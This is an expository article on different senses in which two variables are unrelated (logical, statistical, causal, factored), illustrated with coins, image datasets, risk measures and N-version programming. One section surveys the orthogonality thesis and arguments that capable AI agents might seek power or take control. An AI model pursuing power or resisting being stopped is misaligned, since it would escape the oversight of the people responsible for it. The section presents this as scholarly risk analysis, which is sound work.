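# Logical Compatibility, Statistical Independence and Causal Separation Between Variables

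## What are the different ways in which two variables can be unrelated?

Statistics, causal inference and computer science each give a different precise meaning to the everyday idea that two variables are unrelated. Every combination of two variables' values can be possible, even if certain values nearly always occur together. Two variables can be correlated even though changing either one would not affect the other. One variable can also help cause another without providing any information about the other's value.

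The different notions are easy to confuse because they behave alike. Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, compare a property that concerns which values can occur together with one that concerns probabilities. They argue that the two have fundamentally different definitions, but that both express "irrelevance" and obey the same short list of rules. One rule is symmetry, which means that if X is irrelevant to Y, then Y is irrelevant to X. Stein (2025), in *Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces*, treats logical independence, probabilistic independence and a notion of "separation" from the theory of computer programs as cases of one abstract pattern. A common pattern lets mathematicians reuse proofs, but the properties are not interchangeable. A few basic ideas and a small example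 help show why.

### Variables, states and two coins

A variable is a function that assigns a value to each possible state of affairs under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls such a state a "world", a complete specification of everything in the model. In a model of the American population, one variable might give each person's schooling on a scale from 0 to 5, and another their income in dollars. The definition involves no probabilities. Constantinou and Dawid's non-random variables are functions on the same set, with no further structure.

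Two coin tosses have four possible states. The variable A is 1 if the first coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and B is defined the same way for the second coin. A third variable, C, is the parity of A and B, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. C adds no new states, since A and B together determine it. Any two of the three variables determine the third.

| First coin | Second coin | A | B | C | Probability with fair coins |
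|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| heads | heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The last column is a probability distribution, which means it gives each state a number from 0 to 1 and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of something that happens in several states is the sum of those states' numbers. C = 1 happens in the two middle rows, so its probability is 1/2.

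The conditional probability of one event given another is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the given event. The probability of heads on the first coin, given that the coins differ, is written P(A = 1 | C = 1). Only one row has both A = 1 and C = 1, so this probability is (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, the same as the probability of heads when C is unknown.

The states and the variables do not determine the probability distribution. If the second coin is replaced with one that lands heads nine times in ten, the same four states remain possible and C is still the parity, but the probabilities of the rows, from top to bottom, become 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45. Now P(A = 1 | C = 1) is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.1. When the coins differ, the first is probably tails because the second is probably heads.

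### Causal graphs and interventions

A probability distribution doesn't specify which variables cause which. Researchers represent this with a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the two coins, A and B, and their parity, C, the graph is A → C ← B. The arrow from A to C means that changing A affects C for at least one setting of the other variables. In this case, turning over the first coin changes the parity whether the second coin is held at heads or tails.

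The table of probabilities doesn't determine the graph. Suppose an experimenter tosses the first coin, sets C by tossing a spare coin, and then places the second coin by hand on whichever side makes the parity match C. Each row still has probability 1/4. But the graph is now A → B ← C, and turning the first coin over before the experimenter places the second changes B but not C. Someone who saw only the recorded values of A, B and C couldn't tell which of the two procedures was in use, no matter how many records they saw.

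An intervention would settle the matter. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual causes while leaving the rest of the system to work as before. This is written do(X = x), and on the graph it removes every arrow that points into X. In the original set-up, anyone who observes that C = 1 learns that the coins differ. But if a scorekeeper writes down 1 for C regardless of what the coins show, this neither changes the coins nor gives any information about them.

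In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and has a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1. The deficiency is a common cause of both, and neither affects the other.

She eats a banana on 26% of all days, made up of 18% when she has the deficiency and 8% when she doesn't. Observing her eat one therefore raises the probability of the deficiency from 0.2 to about 0.69. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days with a banana and about 0.12 on days without one. If she instead eats a banana because someone has told her to, the arrow from deficiency to banana is gone. The deficiency then keeps its probability of 0.2 whatever she eats, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 with or without the banana, so bananas have no effect on migraines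 even though observing her eat one is strong evidence of a migraine.

Constantinou and Dawid describe observation and intervention as separate "regimes", each with its own distribution. Most data come from the observational regime, but the question of interest often concerns an interventional one. The simplest way to connect them is to assume that the outcome, given the treatment, has the same distribution in both. Constantinou and Dawid call this assumption typically unrealistic, and it can fail as it does in Cheryl's case, where the probability is 0.65 in one regime and 0.26 in the other.

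### The four questions

The question "are these two variables unrelated?" splits into four questions. The table gives the answer to each for fair coins and the original procedure, in which C is computed from two separate tosses.

| Question | Relative to | Coins A and B | Coin A and parity C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can every combination of their values occur? | a set of possible states | yes | yes |
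| Does knowing one tell us anything about the other? | a probability distribution | no | no |
| Does changing one change the other? | a causal model | no | yes, A changes C |
| Do they share a source of variation? | a factorization | no | yes, the first coin |

On all four counts the two coins are unrelated. The first coin and the parity are unrelated on two counts and related on the other two, so nobody can answer "are A and C unrelated?" without first asking which sense is meant. (Which answers force which others is a matter of proof, and comes later.)

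Whether all combinations can occur depends only on which states are considered, and it is easy to change that set without noticing. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025) also toss two fair coins in *D-separation for applied researchers*, but their third variable is the number of heads. They then keep only the tosses with exactly one head. In that subset, two heads never occur and each coin's result determines the other's, even though the coins themselves have not changed.

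Whether one variable gives information about another depends on the distribution. In the biased coin example, the parity gives a clue to the first coin because the second lands heads nine times in ten. Even under a single distribution, two variables can be unrelated in one sense but not in another. Geiger and Heckerman (1993), in *Dependence and Relevance*, formalised the phrase "two variables have no bearing on each other" in three ways and proved that the three don't always agree. Their counterexample is again a pair of fair coins, this time with a third variable that records both results. Learning how one coin landed gives no information about the other, whether or not the record is already known, so the coins are unrelated by one of the three tests. They fail another test, which requires that all the variables in the model can be divided into two independent groups with one coin in each.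 The record depends on both coins, so it can't be placed in either group.

Questions about change need a causal model, and unlike the other three they have a direction. Turning over the first coin changes the parity, but writing down a different parity doesn't change the coin. So the symmetry rule that holds for Constantinou and Dawid's two properties fails for causal influence. Questions about change can also concern either single cases or overall frequencies. In any single toss, turning over the first coin flips C, but over many tosses with a fair second coin, C equals 1 in half of them whichever way the first coin is set. The "yes" in the table refers to single cases, and anyone who claims that one thing has "no effect" on another should specify which they mean.

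The idea of a source of variation comes from work on factored spaces. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) represent the set of states as a product of factors, like a grid with one axis per factor, and ask which factors a variable depends on. If each coin has its own axis, A depends on the first axis and C depends on both, so A and C share the first. But the values of A and C together also pick out a single row of the table, so A and C can serve as the axes instead, and then B depends on both. The whole set can also be treated as a single factor, in which case any two variables that vary at all share a source. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of these choices, but the first matches how the result was actually produced, by two separate tosses.

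### Animals and their backgrounds

In photographs, cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* that a cow on sand is unlikely but not impossible. All the combinations can therefore occur, but the background is still a good clue to the animal. The background does not cause the animal's species, since leading a cow onto a beach does not change what animal it is.

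Image-recognition software has a history of relying on the background to identify an animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial system a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water and seashore but not cow. Their main data came from camera traps, which stay in one spot and photograph whatever walks past. The background at any one camera hardly changes, so it provides little information about which animal is in the picture. But the mix of species differs between cameras, so the background becomes informative once the pictures are pooled. A classifier trained on whole images from some of the cameras got 19% of new pictures from the same places wrong, and 41% of pictures from places not in its training data.

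In photographs from the wild, nobody knows exactly how animal and background came to be paired. For the Waterbirds dataset the procedure is known, because Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, putting waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images of each kind:

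| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Every combination of bird and background occurs, but the background is still very informative about the type of bird, since 95% of the waterbirds are on water, compared with 5% of the landbirds. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images.

Whether changing the bird changes the background depends on which process the causal model describes. In a finished picture, the bird and background are separate layers, and replacing either leaves the other intact. In the procedure that made the pictures, the kind of bird guided the choice of background, so there is an arrow from bird to background. Swapping a landbird for a waterbird before that choice raises the chance of a water background from about 5% to about 95%. The two therefore share a source of variation,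 even though the bird and background images came from two unconnected collections.

Whether a combination is rare or missing matters in practice. Roder and Schweighofer trained classifiers on the full set and again without the 240 images in the two small cells. With ordinary training, removing those images lowered accuracy on the worst of the four groups from about 75% to 33%. The background was a strong clue in both training sets, but in the second, no image contradicted it.

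Their remedy relies on the bird and background being separate layers. One network, trained on 287 labelled images, finds the bird in each picture, and another fills in the hole left by the bird. The program then pastes each bird onto a randomly drawn background, regardless of the kind of bird. This restores the missing combinations and removes the arrow from bird to background, so neither helps predict the other. The classifier trained this way reached about 92% on its worst group, still without any original photographs from the two small cells.

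## When can every combination of two variables' values occur?

Two variables are variation independent when every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other. Dawid (2001), in *Some Variations on Variation Independence*, notes that the property has uses in statistics and artificial intelligence.

The formal definition comes from Constantinou and Dawid. The range of a variable X, written R(X), is the set of values that X takes across all the possible states. R(X | y, z) is the set of values that X takes in the states where Y = y and Z = z. X is variation independent of Y given Z if, for every y and z that occur together,

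R(X | y, z) = R(X | z).

In other words, learning Y doesn't rule out any more values of X for someone who already knows Z. Without a third variable, the condition is R(X | y) = R(X) for every y.

Suppose a restaurant offers different set menus at lunch and dinner. Each cell below shows the meal at which a diner can order that main course with that dessert.

| | Fruit | Cake | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
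| Soup | lunch | lunch | never |
| Salad | lunch | lunch | never |
| Steak | never | dinner | dinner |
| Fish | never | dinner | dinner |

At lunch, diners can have either fruit or cake with either soup or salad. At dinner, they can have either cake or cheese with either steak or fish. The main course is therefore variation independent of the dessert, given the sitting. It isn't if we ignore the sitting, because fruit and steak are never served at the same sitting and so can't occur together.

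Constantinou and Dawid prove that an equivalent condition is R(X, Y | z) = R(X | z) × R(Y | z) for every z, where the multiplication sign means the set of all pairs. In the table, this means the lunch cells fill one complete rectangle and the dinner cells fill another. A rectangle has no empty cells exactly when each of its columns contains every main course served at that sitting. The rectangle also makes it easy to see that the property is symmetric. When the number of values is finite, it is enough to count the pairs. Four mains and three desserts would make 12 pairs, but the restaurant serves only 8.

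### Free in pairs but not together

The two coins and their parity are three bits whose sum is always even. Any two of them can take all four combinations of values, so each pair is variation independent. But the three together can take only four of the eight combinations, because any two determine the third.

The same thing happens with longer strings. If ten bits must have an even sum, any nine of them can take any values, and those values determine the tenth. Checking every group of nine would not reveal this constraint, even though it rules out half of the 1,024 combinations of all ten bits. The claim that many variables can all vary freely together is therefore much stronger than the claim that any two of them can.

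### Risks, differences and odds

Medical statistics has a well-studied example. Let p₀, the baseline risk, be the probability of some outcome without a treatment, and let p₁ be its probability with the treatment. The odds ratio is one of several common measures of the treatment's effect. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Measure | Formula | Possible values if p₀ = 0.5 | Possible values if p₀ = 0.9 |
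|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.9 to 0.1 |
| Relative risk | p₁ / p₀ | 0 to 2 | 0 to about 1.11 |
| Odds ratio | odds with treatment / odds without | anything from 0 up | anything from 0 up |

With a baseline risk of 0.9, the risk difference can't exceed 0.1, because p₁ can't exceed 1. A risk difference of 0.3 is possible at a baseline risk of 0.5 but not at 0.9, so the risk difference and the baseline risk are not variation independent. An odds ratio of 3 is possible at both baselines. A baseline risk of 0.9 means odds of 9, and tripling those gives odds of 27, which correspond to a risk of 27/28, or about 0.96. Multiplying the baseline odds by any positive number gives odds that correspond to a probability below 1, so the odds ratio and the baseline risk are variation independent.

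Richardson, Robins and Wang (2015) explain in *On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* that this causes problems in practice. A model that estimates the relative risk and the baseline risk separately can predict a probability above 1. For example, a relative risk of 2 and a baseline risk of 0.6 give 1.2. Software that fits such models often fails to converge on an estimate. Many researchers avoid these problems by reporting odds ratios, but Richardson and colleagues object that the question should determine the choice of model, and most people find risk differences and relative risks easier to interpret.

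Rescaling either variable by itself leaves the same combinations missing. Dawid shows that variation independence can be restated in terms of how each variable sorts the states into groups, and rescaling only relabels those groups. Richardson and colleagues instead replace the baseline risk with the odds product, which is the odds with treatment multiplied by the odds without. Any relative risk can occur with any odds product. For example, a relative risk of 2 and an odds product of 1 give risks of 1/3 and 2/3, and if the odds product rises to 81, the risks become about 0.494 and 0.988. The risk difference is also variation independent of the odds product, so whether the risk difference is "free" depends on which variable it is paired with.

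A measure that can stay constant as baseline risk changes won't necessarily do so. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Doi and colleagues call the odds ratio "portable" because one odds ratio can hold across studies with very different baseline risks, while one relative risk can't. They are right about which combinations are possible. But in *Rejoinder to discussions on "Instrumental variable estimation of the causal hazard ratio"*, Wang, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022) describe a "common confusion" between what can vary freely and what is likely to be constant in nature. They were answering critics who expected risk differences to vary more between patients, partly because a baseline risk near 0.95 leaves little room for the risk to increase. Wang and colleagues reply that fixing the odds product doesn't limit the risk difference in this way, and that there is no known reason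 why the baseline risk would be more fundamental in nature than the odds product.

Whether odds ratios stay constant is an empirical question. In *Controversy and Debate*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues examined how odds ratios correlate with baseline risk across the studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that odds ratios are not portable. In a follow-up of 20,198 meta-analyses, Xiao (2021) and six co-authors called Doi and colleagues' reasoning circular because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant. The correlations can also mislead, because a chance error in a study's baseline risk enters its odds ratio too and can make the two look related when they aren't.

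Another approach is to count possibilities, but this requires a choice of weights that the set of possibilities doesn't determine. Ding and VanderWeele considered two groups of patients, each with a treated and an untreated risk. They drew three of the four risks uniformly at random and asked how often some value of the fourth would make the effect equal in both groups. Such a value existed 75% of the time for the relative risk and 100% of the time for the odds ratio. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, points out that these figures depend on spreading probability evenly over risks. If it is spread over relative risks and odds products instead, the figure for the relative risk is also 100%, and Wang constructs a third, artificial choice under which the figure for the odds ratio is lower.

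### Different kinds of possibility

"Can occur" has several meanings. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), no bachelor can be married because of what "bachelor" means, nothing can travel faster than light because of a law of nature, nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour because no aircraft yet is fast enough, and someone can't leave a palace because the doors are locked.

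Variation independence can hold under one kind of possibility and fail under another, because each kind allows a different set of states. One example is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

| Kind of possibility | Which states count | Settings of a network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | those consistent with the laws of logic | every list of numbers of the right length |
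| Physical | those consistent with the laws of nature | every list that some physical device could store |
| Reachable | those that a given process could produce | every list that training could end with |
| Positive probability | those in the support of a given distribution | every list that has some chance of resulting when training starts from random weights |

Restricting a set of states can remove combinations of values. It can also create variation independence, because it can remove individual values too. The restaurant's full menu lacks variation independence, but its dinner menu has it because nobody can order fruit at dinner. If every individual value remains available, a combination missing from the larger set is still missing from the smaller one, so the smaller set also lacks variation independence.

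Two combinations of bird and background were outside the support of Roder and Schweighofer's reduced training set, but waterbirds could still stand on land. Some researchers use factorized support as a training goal. It is variation independence applied to a support, so it concerns the last row of the table rather than the first.

### Intelligence and final goals

A well-known claim about AI requires only variation independence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on an island, or to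 make as many paperclips as possible.

In the notation above, R(goal | intelligence) is nearly the same as R(goal) at every level of intelligence. The two aren't identical because some combinations seem impossible. A very simple system might lack the memory to represent a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom accepts both exceptions. He also notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a goal of one's choosing.

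One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom replies with David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire, but the thesis doesn't depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be excellent at planning without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

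Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. His argument moves through progressively narrower kinds of possibility:

- **In theory.** AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power. It works with whatever goal is plugged into it. Armstrong then imagines such an agent designing a smaller one that could exist in the real world and would share its goal. To deny that this could succeed, someone would have to name a goal that no efficient agent could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one.
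- **At human level.** People have had an enormous variety of goals, and an AI modelled on a person could share that person's. People also work hard at almost anything when someone holds a gun to their heads. An AI could contain both parties, with one simple component that checks progress towards a goal and punishes the rest of the system for falling short.
- **Above human level.** Here Armstrong distinguishes incompleteness, the claim that there are some goals no superintelligence of human design could have, from convergence, the claim that all such systems would end up with one of a few goals. He thinks convergence very unlikely, since designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it.

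Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would be enough to refute the thesis at that level. Much of his case also rests on how surprising it would be if the thesis were false. This is persuasive for paperclips, because nobody has suggested why an efficient agent couldn't want them, but it doesn't prove the thesis for every goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that agents of any intelligence can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form is that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. If aliens offered humanity a million dollars for each paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and according to the strong form, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at it. The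 weak form requires only that one such agent exist among all possible designs.

The strong form goes beyond variation independence because it concerns how hard each combination is to produce. One way to make it precise is to assume that the length of the shortest program for an agent is roughly the length needed for its intelligence plus the length needed for its goal. If each extra bit halved the probability of getting that agent, adding lengths would mean multiplying probabilities, and intelligence and goals would be statistically independent. But real AI systems don't come from drawing programs at random according to their length.

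Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, rejects the strong form. She also rejects the opposite view, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. Her own position is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making everyone's the same. Her arguments include these:

- An agent expresses its goals in terms of what it believes exists. More intelligent agents revise those beliefs, and there may be no clean way to translate an old goal into the new terms.
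- Simple agents tend not to have consistent preferences, while very intelligent ones are under pressure to develop them. Some combinations are therefore awkward.
- An agent's behaviour doesn't determine which part of it is belief and which is value. If someone doubles the weight they give to the chance of rain, relative to sunshine, and halves how much they care about what happens when it rains, they will make exactly the same choices. Beliefs change with intelligence, so it is doubtful that there is a separate "value" part that never does.

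Taylor considers the last argument weaker than the one about consistent preferences. In the discussion below the essay, she adds that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. This rules out some combinations at the low end of intelligence, much as Bostrom's exceptions do. At the high end, she grants that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent, so she mainly disagrees with the strong form. She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 would be orthogonal, but says it's unclear what the number measures. A commenter suggested 60 degrees and argued that the weak thesis survives, while nobody yet knows how likely different ways of building agents are to produce each goal.

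### From "possible" to "uncorrelated"

The name of the thesis invites a stronger reading because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom's picture of two axes along which agents can "freely vary" does little to discourage that reading. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes three claims that people make under this name: that almost any pairing of goals with high intelligence is possible, that there is a substantial chance of AI being unfriendly, and that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. The essay criticizes people for defending the first claim and then drawing conclusions that need one of the others.

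Its author ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people answered that, according to the thesis, intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The author notes that some people in the first poll may have read "no relationship" as "neither logically implies the other", and that an early comment on the second called the statistical reading clearly false, which probably put others off choosing it. The author estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean independence. The polls are too small to narrow that range, but they suggest that the wording affects the answer.

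The two readings differ greatly. Suppose that developers build a thousand highly intelligent systems and 999 of them are friendly. The weak thesis holds because both kinds of goal occur, but a prediction that any one of these systems is friendly will nearly always be correct. The weak thesis would also hold if 999 were hostile instead.

Critics sometimes make the same mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas in living things intelligence evolved to serve survival. That origin is a reason to expect intelligence and values to be correlated in evolved creatures, but it doesn't rule out any combination of the two. Bostrom himself expects evolved aliens to have familiar motives, such as the desire for food and safety.

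### What a forecast would need

A forecaster needs probabilities to predict the goals of real AI systems, and the thesis provides none. A common argument is that human-friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so an AI is unlikely to have one. Like Ding and VanderWeele's percentages, this argument depends on how the possibilities are weighted. Equal weights are hard to justify, because programmers don't choose at random from all possible programs. One commenter on the forum essay, borrowing an analogy from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, argued that cars could in principle have any goals, but that this is almost no help in predicting the goals they will have.

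The relevant probabilities depend on how people build the systems. The forum essay lists reasons why the probabilities might favour friendly goals, including that the great majority of developers want friendly AI and that the easiest route to advanced AI might be to copy human brains. But Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals remain stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves, and that these may not include human-friendly goals. If they do not, friendly superintelligence would be logically possible but unachievable.

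An April 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, instead predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but argues that such an agent would be at a disadvantage because it must keep its goal fixed while its understanding of the world changes. The author doesn't expect the winners to be kind to humans, and concedes that an agent with a crude goal might take control before competition could eliminate it. One commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat clever ones. The author says evidence against the prediction would include increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets as their picture of the world changes.

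Predicting harm from unusual goals requires a further premise, usually instrumental convergence. This is Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) combines this claim with the orthogonality thesis to argue that if agents with most possible goals would seek power, then before deploying a new system, nobody should be extremely confident that it won't. Predicting catastrophe also requires assuming that the system is capable enough to succeed and that nobody will stop it in time.

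Defenders of the thesis mostly accept this. Steven Byrnes, replying to the forum essay, wrote that the real thesis is the claim about possibility, and that it doesn't show by itself that making AI safe is hard. He thought the essay exaggerated how many experts argue otherwise. The essay's author answered that the concern was with non-experts, who decide where to give money and what to work on. Another reader admitted having believed that the thesis was the main reason researchers were worried. Its defenders value it chiefly as a reply to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to be good. Yudkowsky concludes from it that a nice AI can be built, but that if the attempt goes wrong, the AI won't become nice just because it is intelligent.

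## When does knowing one variable tell us nothing about another?

Variation independence requires only that every combination of values can occur. Statistical independence requires each combination to occur exactly as often as the separate probabilities of its parts would predict. Formally, X and Y are statistically independent if, for every value x and every value y,

P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y),

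where the left side is the probability that both values occur together. Two fair coins both land heads with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, and the same goes for the other three results. Dividing both sides by P(Y = y) gives P(X = x | Y = y) = P(X = x), so someone who learns Y has no reason to change the probabilities they give to X. (For variables that range over a continuum, such as height, statisticians use densities instead of probabilities.)

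X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if the same rule holds once Z is known:

P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z) × P(Y = y | Z = z).

Constantinou and Dawid prove that this is equivalent to saying that Y adds nothing about X for someone who already knows Z.

Independence given a third variable does not imply independence overall, or vice versa. On days when Cheryl has her potassium deficiency, she both eats a banana and gets a migraine with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On other days, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The two events are therefore independent given whether she has the deficiency. Over all days, though, they occur together with probability 0.17, whereas independence would give 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. The fair coins are independent overall, but given the parity, either coin determines the other.

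As with the biased coin, independence depends on the probability distribution, so it can appear or disappear when the population changes. If a supplement cured Cheryl's deficiency, only ordinary days would remain, and her bananas and migraines would become independent because the mix of days had changed, even though ordinary days were the same as before. Some independences hold because of how the process is built, even when the probabilities change, but the definition doesn't require this.

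### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how far two variables are from independence. It compares the probability of each combination with the product that independence would give, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages the results over all the combinations:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ].

Mutual information, measured in bits, is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise. If both coins are fair, the mutual information between the first coin and the parity of the two coins is 0 bits. If the first coin is fair but the second lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to reveal the first coin completely.

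### Two weaker conditions

Correlation is a more familiar measure, but it captures only how closely two variables follow a straight line. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X². The covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y. XY equals X³, so it averages 0, as does X. The correlation is therefore zero, even though X determines Y completely and the two have 0.92 bits of mutual information. This can't happen when both variables have only two values, such as "failed" and "worked". If those are coded as 1 and 0, the covariance is P(both fail) − P(first fails) × P(second fails), which is zero only when the variables are independent.

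As with variation independence, pairwise independence is weaker than joint independence. Joint independence requires the probability of every full combination of values to equal the product of their separate probabilities. With fair coins, any two of A, B and C are independent, but all three are never 1 together. If they were jointly independent, all three would be 1 an eighth of the time. If C were instead 1 when the coins match, each pair would still be independent, but all three would be 1 a quarter of the time. So if 1 stood for a failed alarm, checking only pairs of alarms wouldn't show whether all three fail together never, an eighth of the time or a quarter of the time.

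### Two safeguards

Suppose each of two safety checks misses 1 dangerous case in 100. If their misses are statistically independent, both checks miss the same case 1 time in 10,000. This calculation is common in safety arguments, but it requires statistical independence. It isn't enough that either check can fail without the other, or that neither check affects the other.

Now suppose that some cases are harder than others, and that within each class the checks do miss independently.

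| Cases | Share of all cases | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 10% | 9.1% | 0.8281% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.0829% |

Each check still misses 1 case in 100, but both now miss the same case about 8.3 times in 10,000. Of the cases the first check misses, 91% are hard, so the second check misses 8.3% of them instead of 1%. Adding a third check of the same kind would leave about 75 missed cases per million, compared with 1 per million if the checks were independent.

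This is easy to miss with the usual measures of dependence. The correlation between the two checks' misses is only 0.07, and their mutual information is less than 0.002 bits. For two checks with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ between their misses, the probability that the second misses what the first has missed is p + ρ(1 − p). When p is tiny, even a small correlation accounts for most of that probability.

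The second check is still worth having because it cuts misses by a factor of 12, but someone who assumed independence in a safety argument would have predicted a factor of 100. Independence doesn't guarantee safety either. If every case were hard, the checks would be independent again, but 83 cases in 10,000 would get past both.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same requirements, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority produce. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 used a similar method, in which two programs disconnected the system if they disagreed. The promised gain in reliability assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

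Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the resulting 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their output with a reference program's.

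The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. Programs from different universities also failed together, and one from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times.

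About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot to test for 180. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Programs that share a fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but the failures coincided on only eight inputs.

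Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion about N-version programming to this one application. Some supporters of the method, including Algirdas Avizienis, argued that a better development process could keep failures independent, and cited their own experiments.

### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a reason to expect this even when programmers have no contact at all. Take everyone who might write the program, and for each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. If a company picks two programmers at random and runs their programs on a random input, each program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs. On a given input both fail with probability θ(x)², so overall they fail together with probability E[θ²]. The gap between this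 and what independence predicts is

E[θ²] − E[θ]² = the variance of θ.

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for essentially every input. So separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. In the safety-check example, the variance is 7.29 in 10,000, and adding it to the 1 in 10,000 expected under independence gives the 8.29 in the table. Programs that rarely fail can still be far from independent if their failures are spread unevenly across inputs.

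Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. If difficulty varied between inputs by an amount they considered reasonable, achieving that failure rate would take seventeen versions. On any input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

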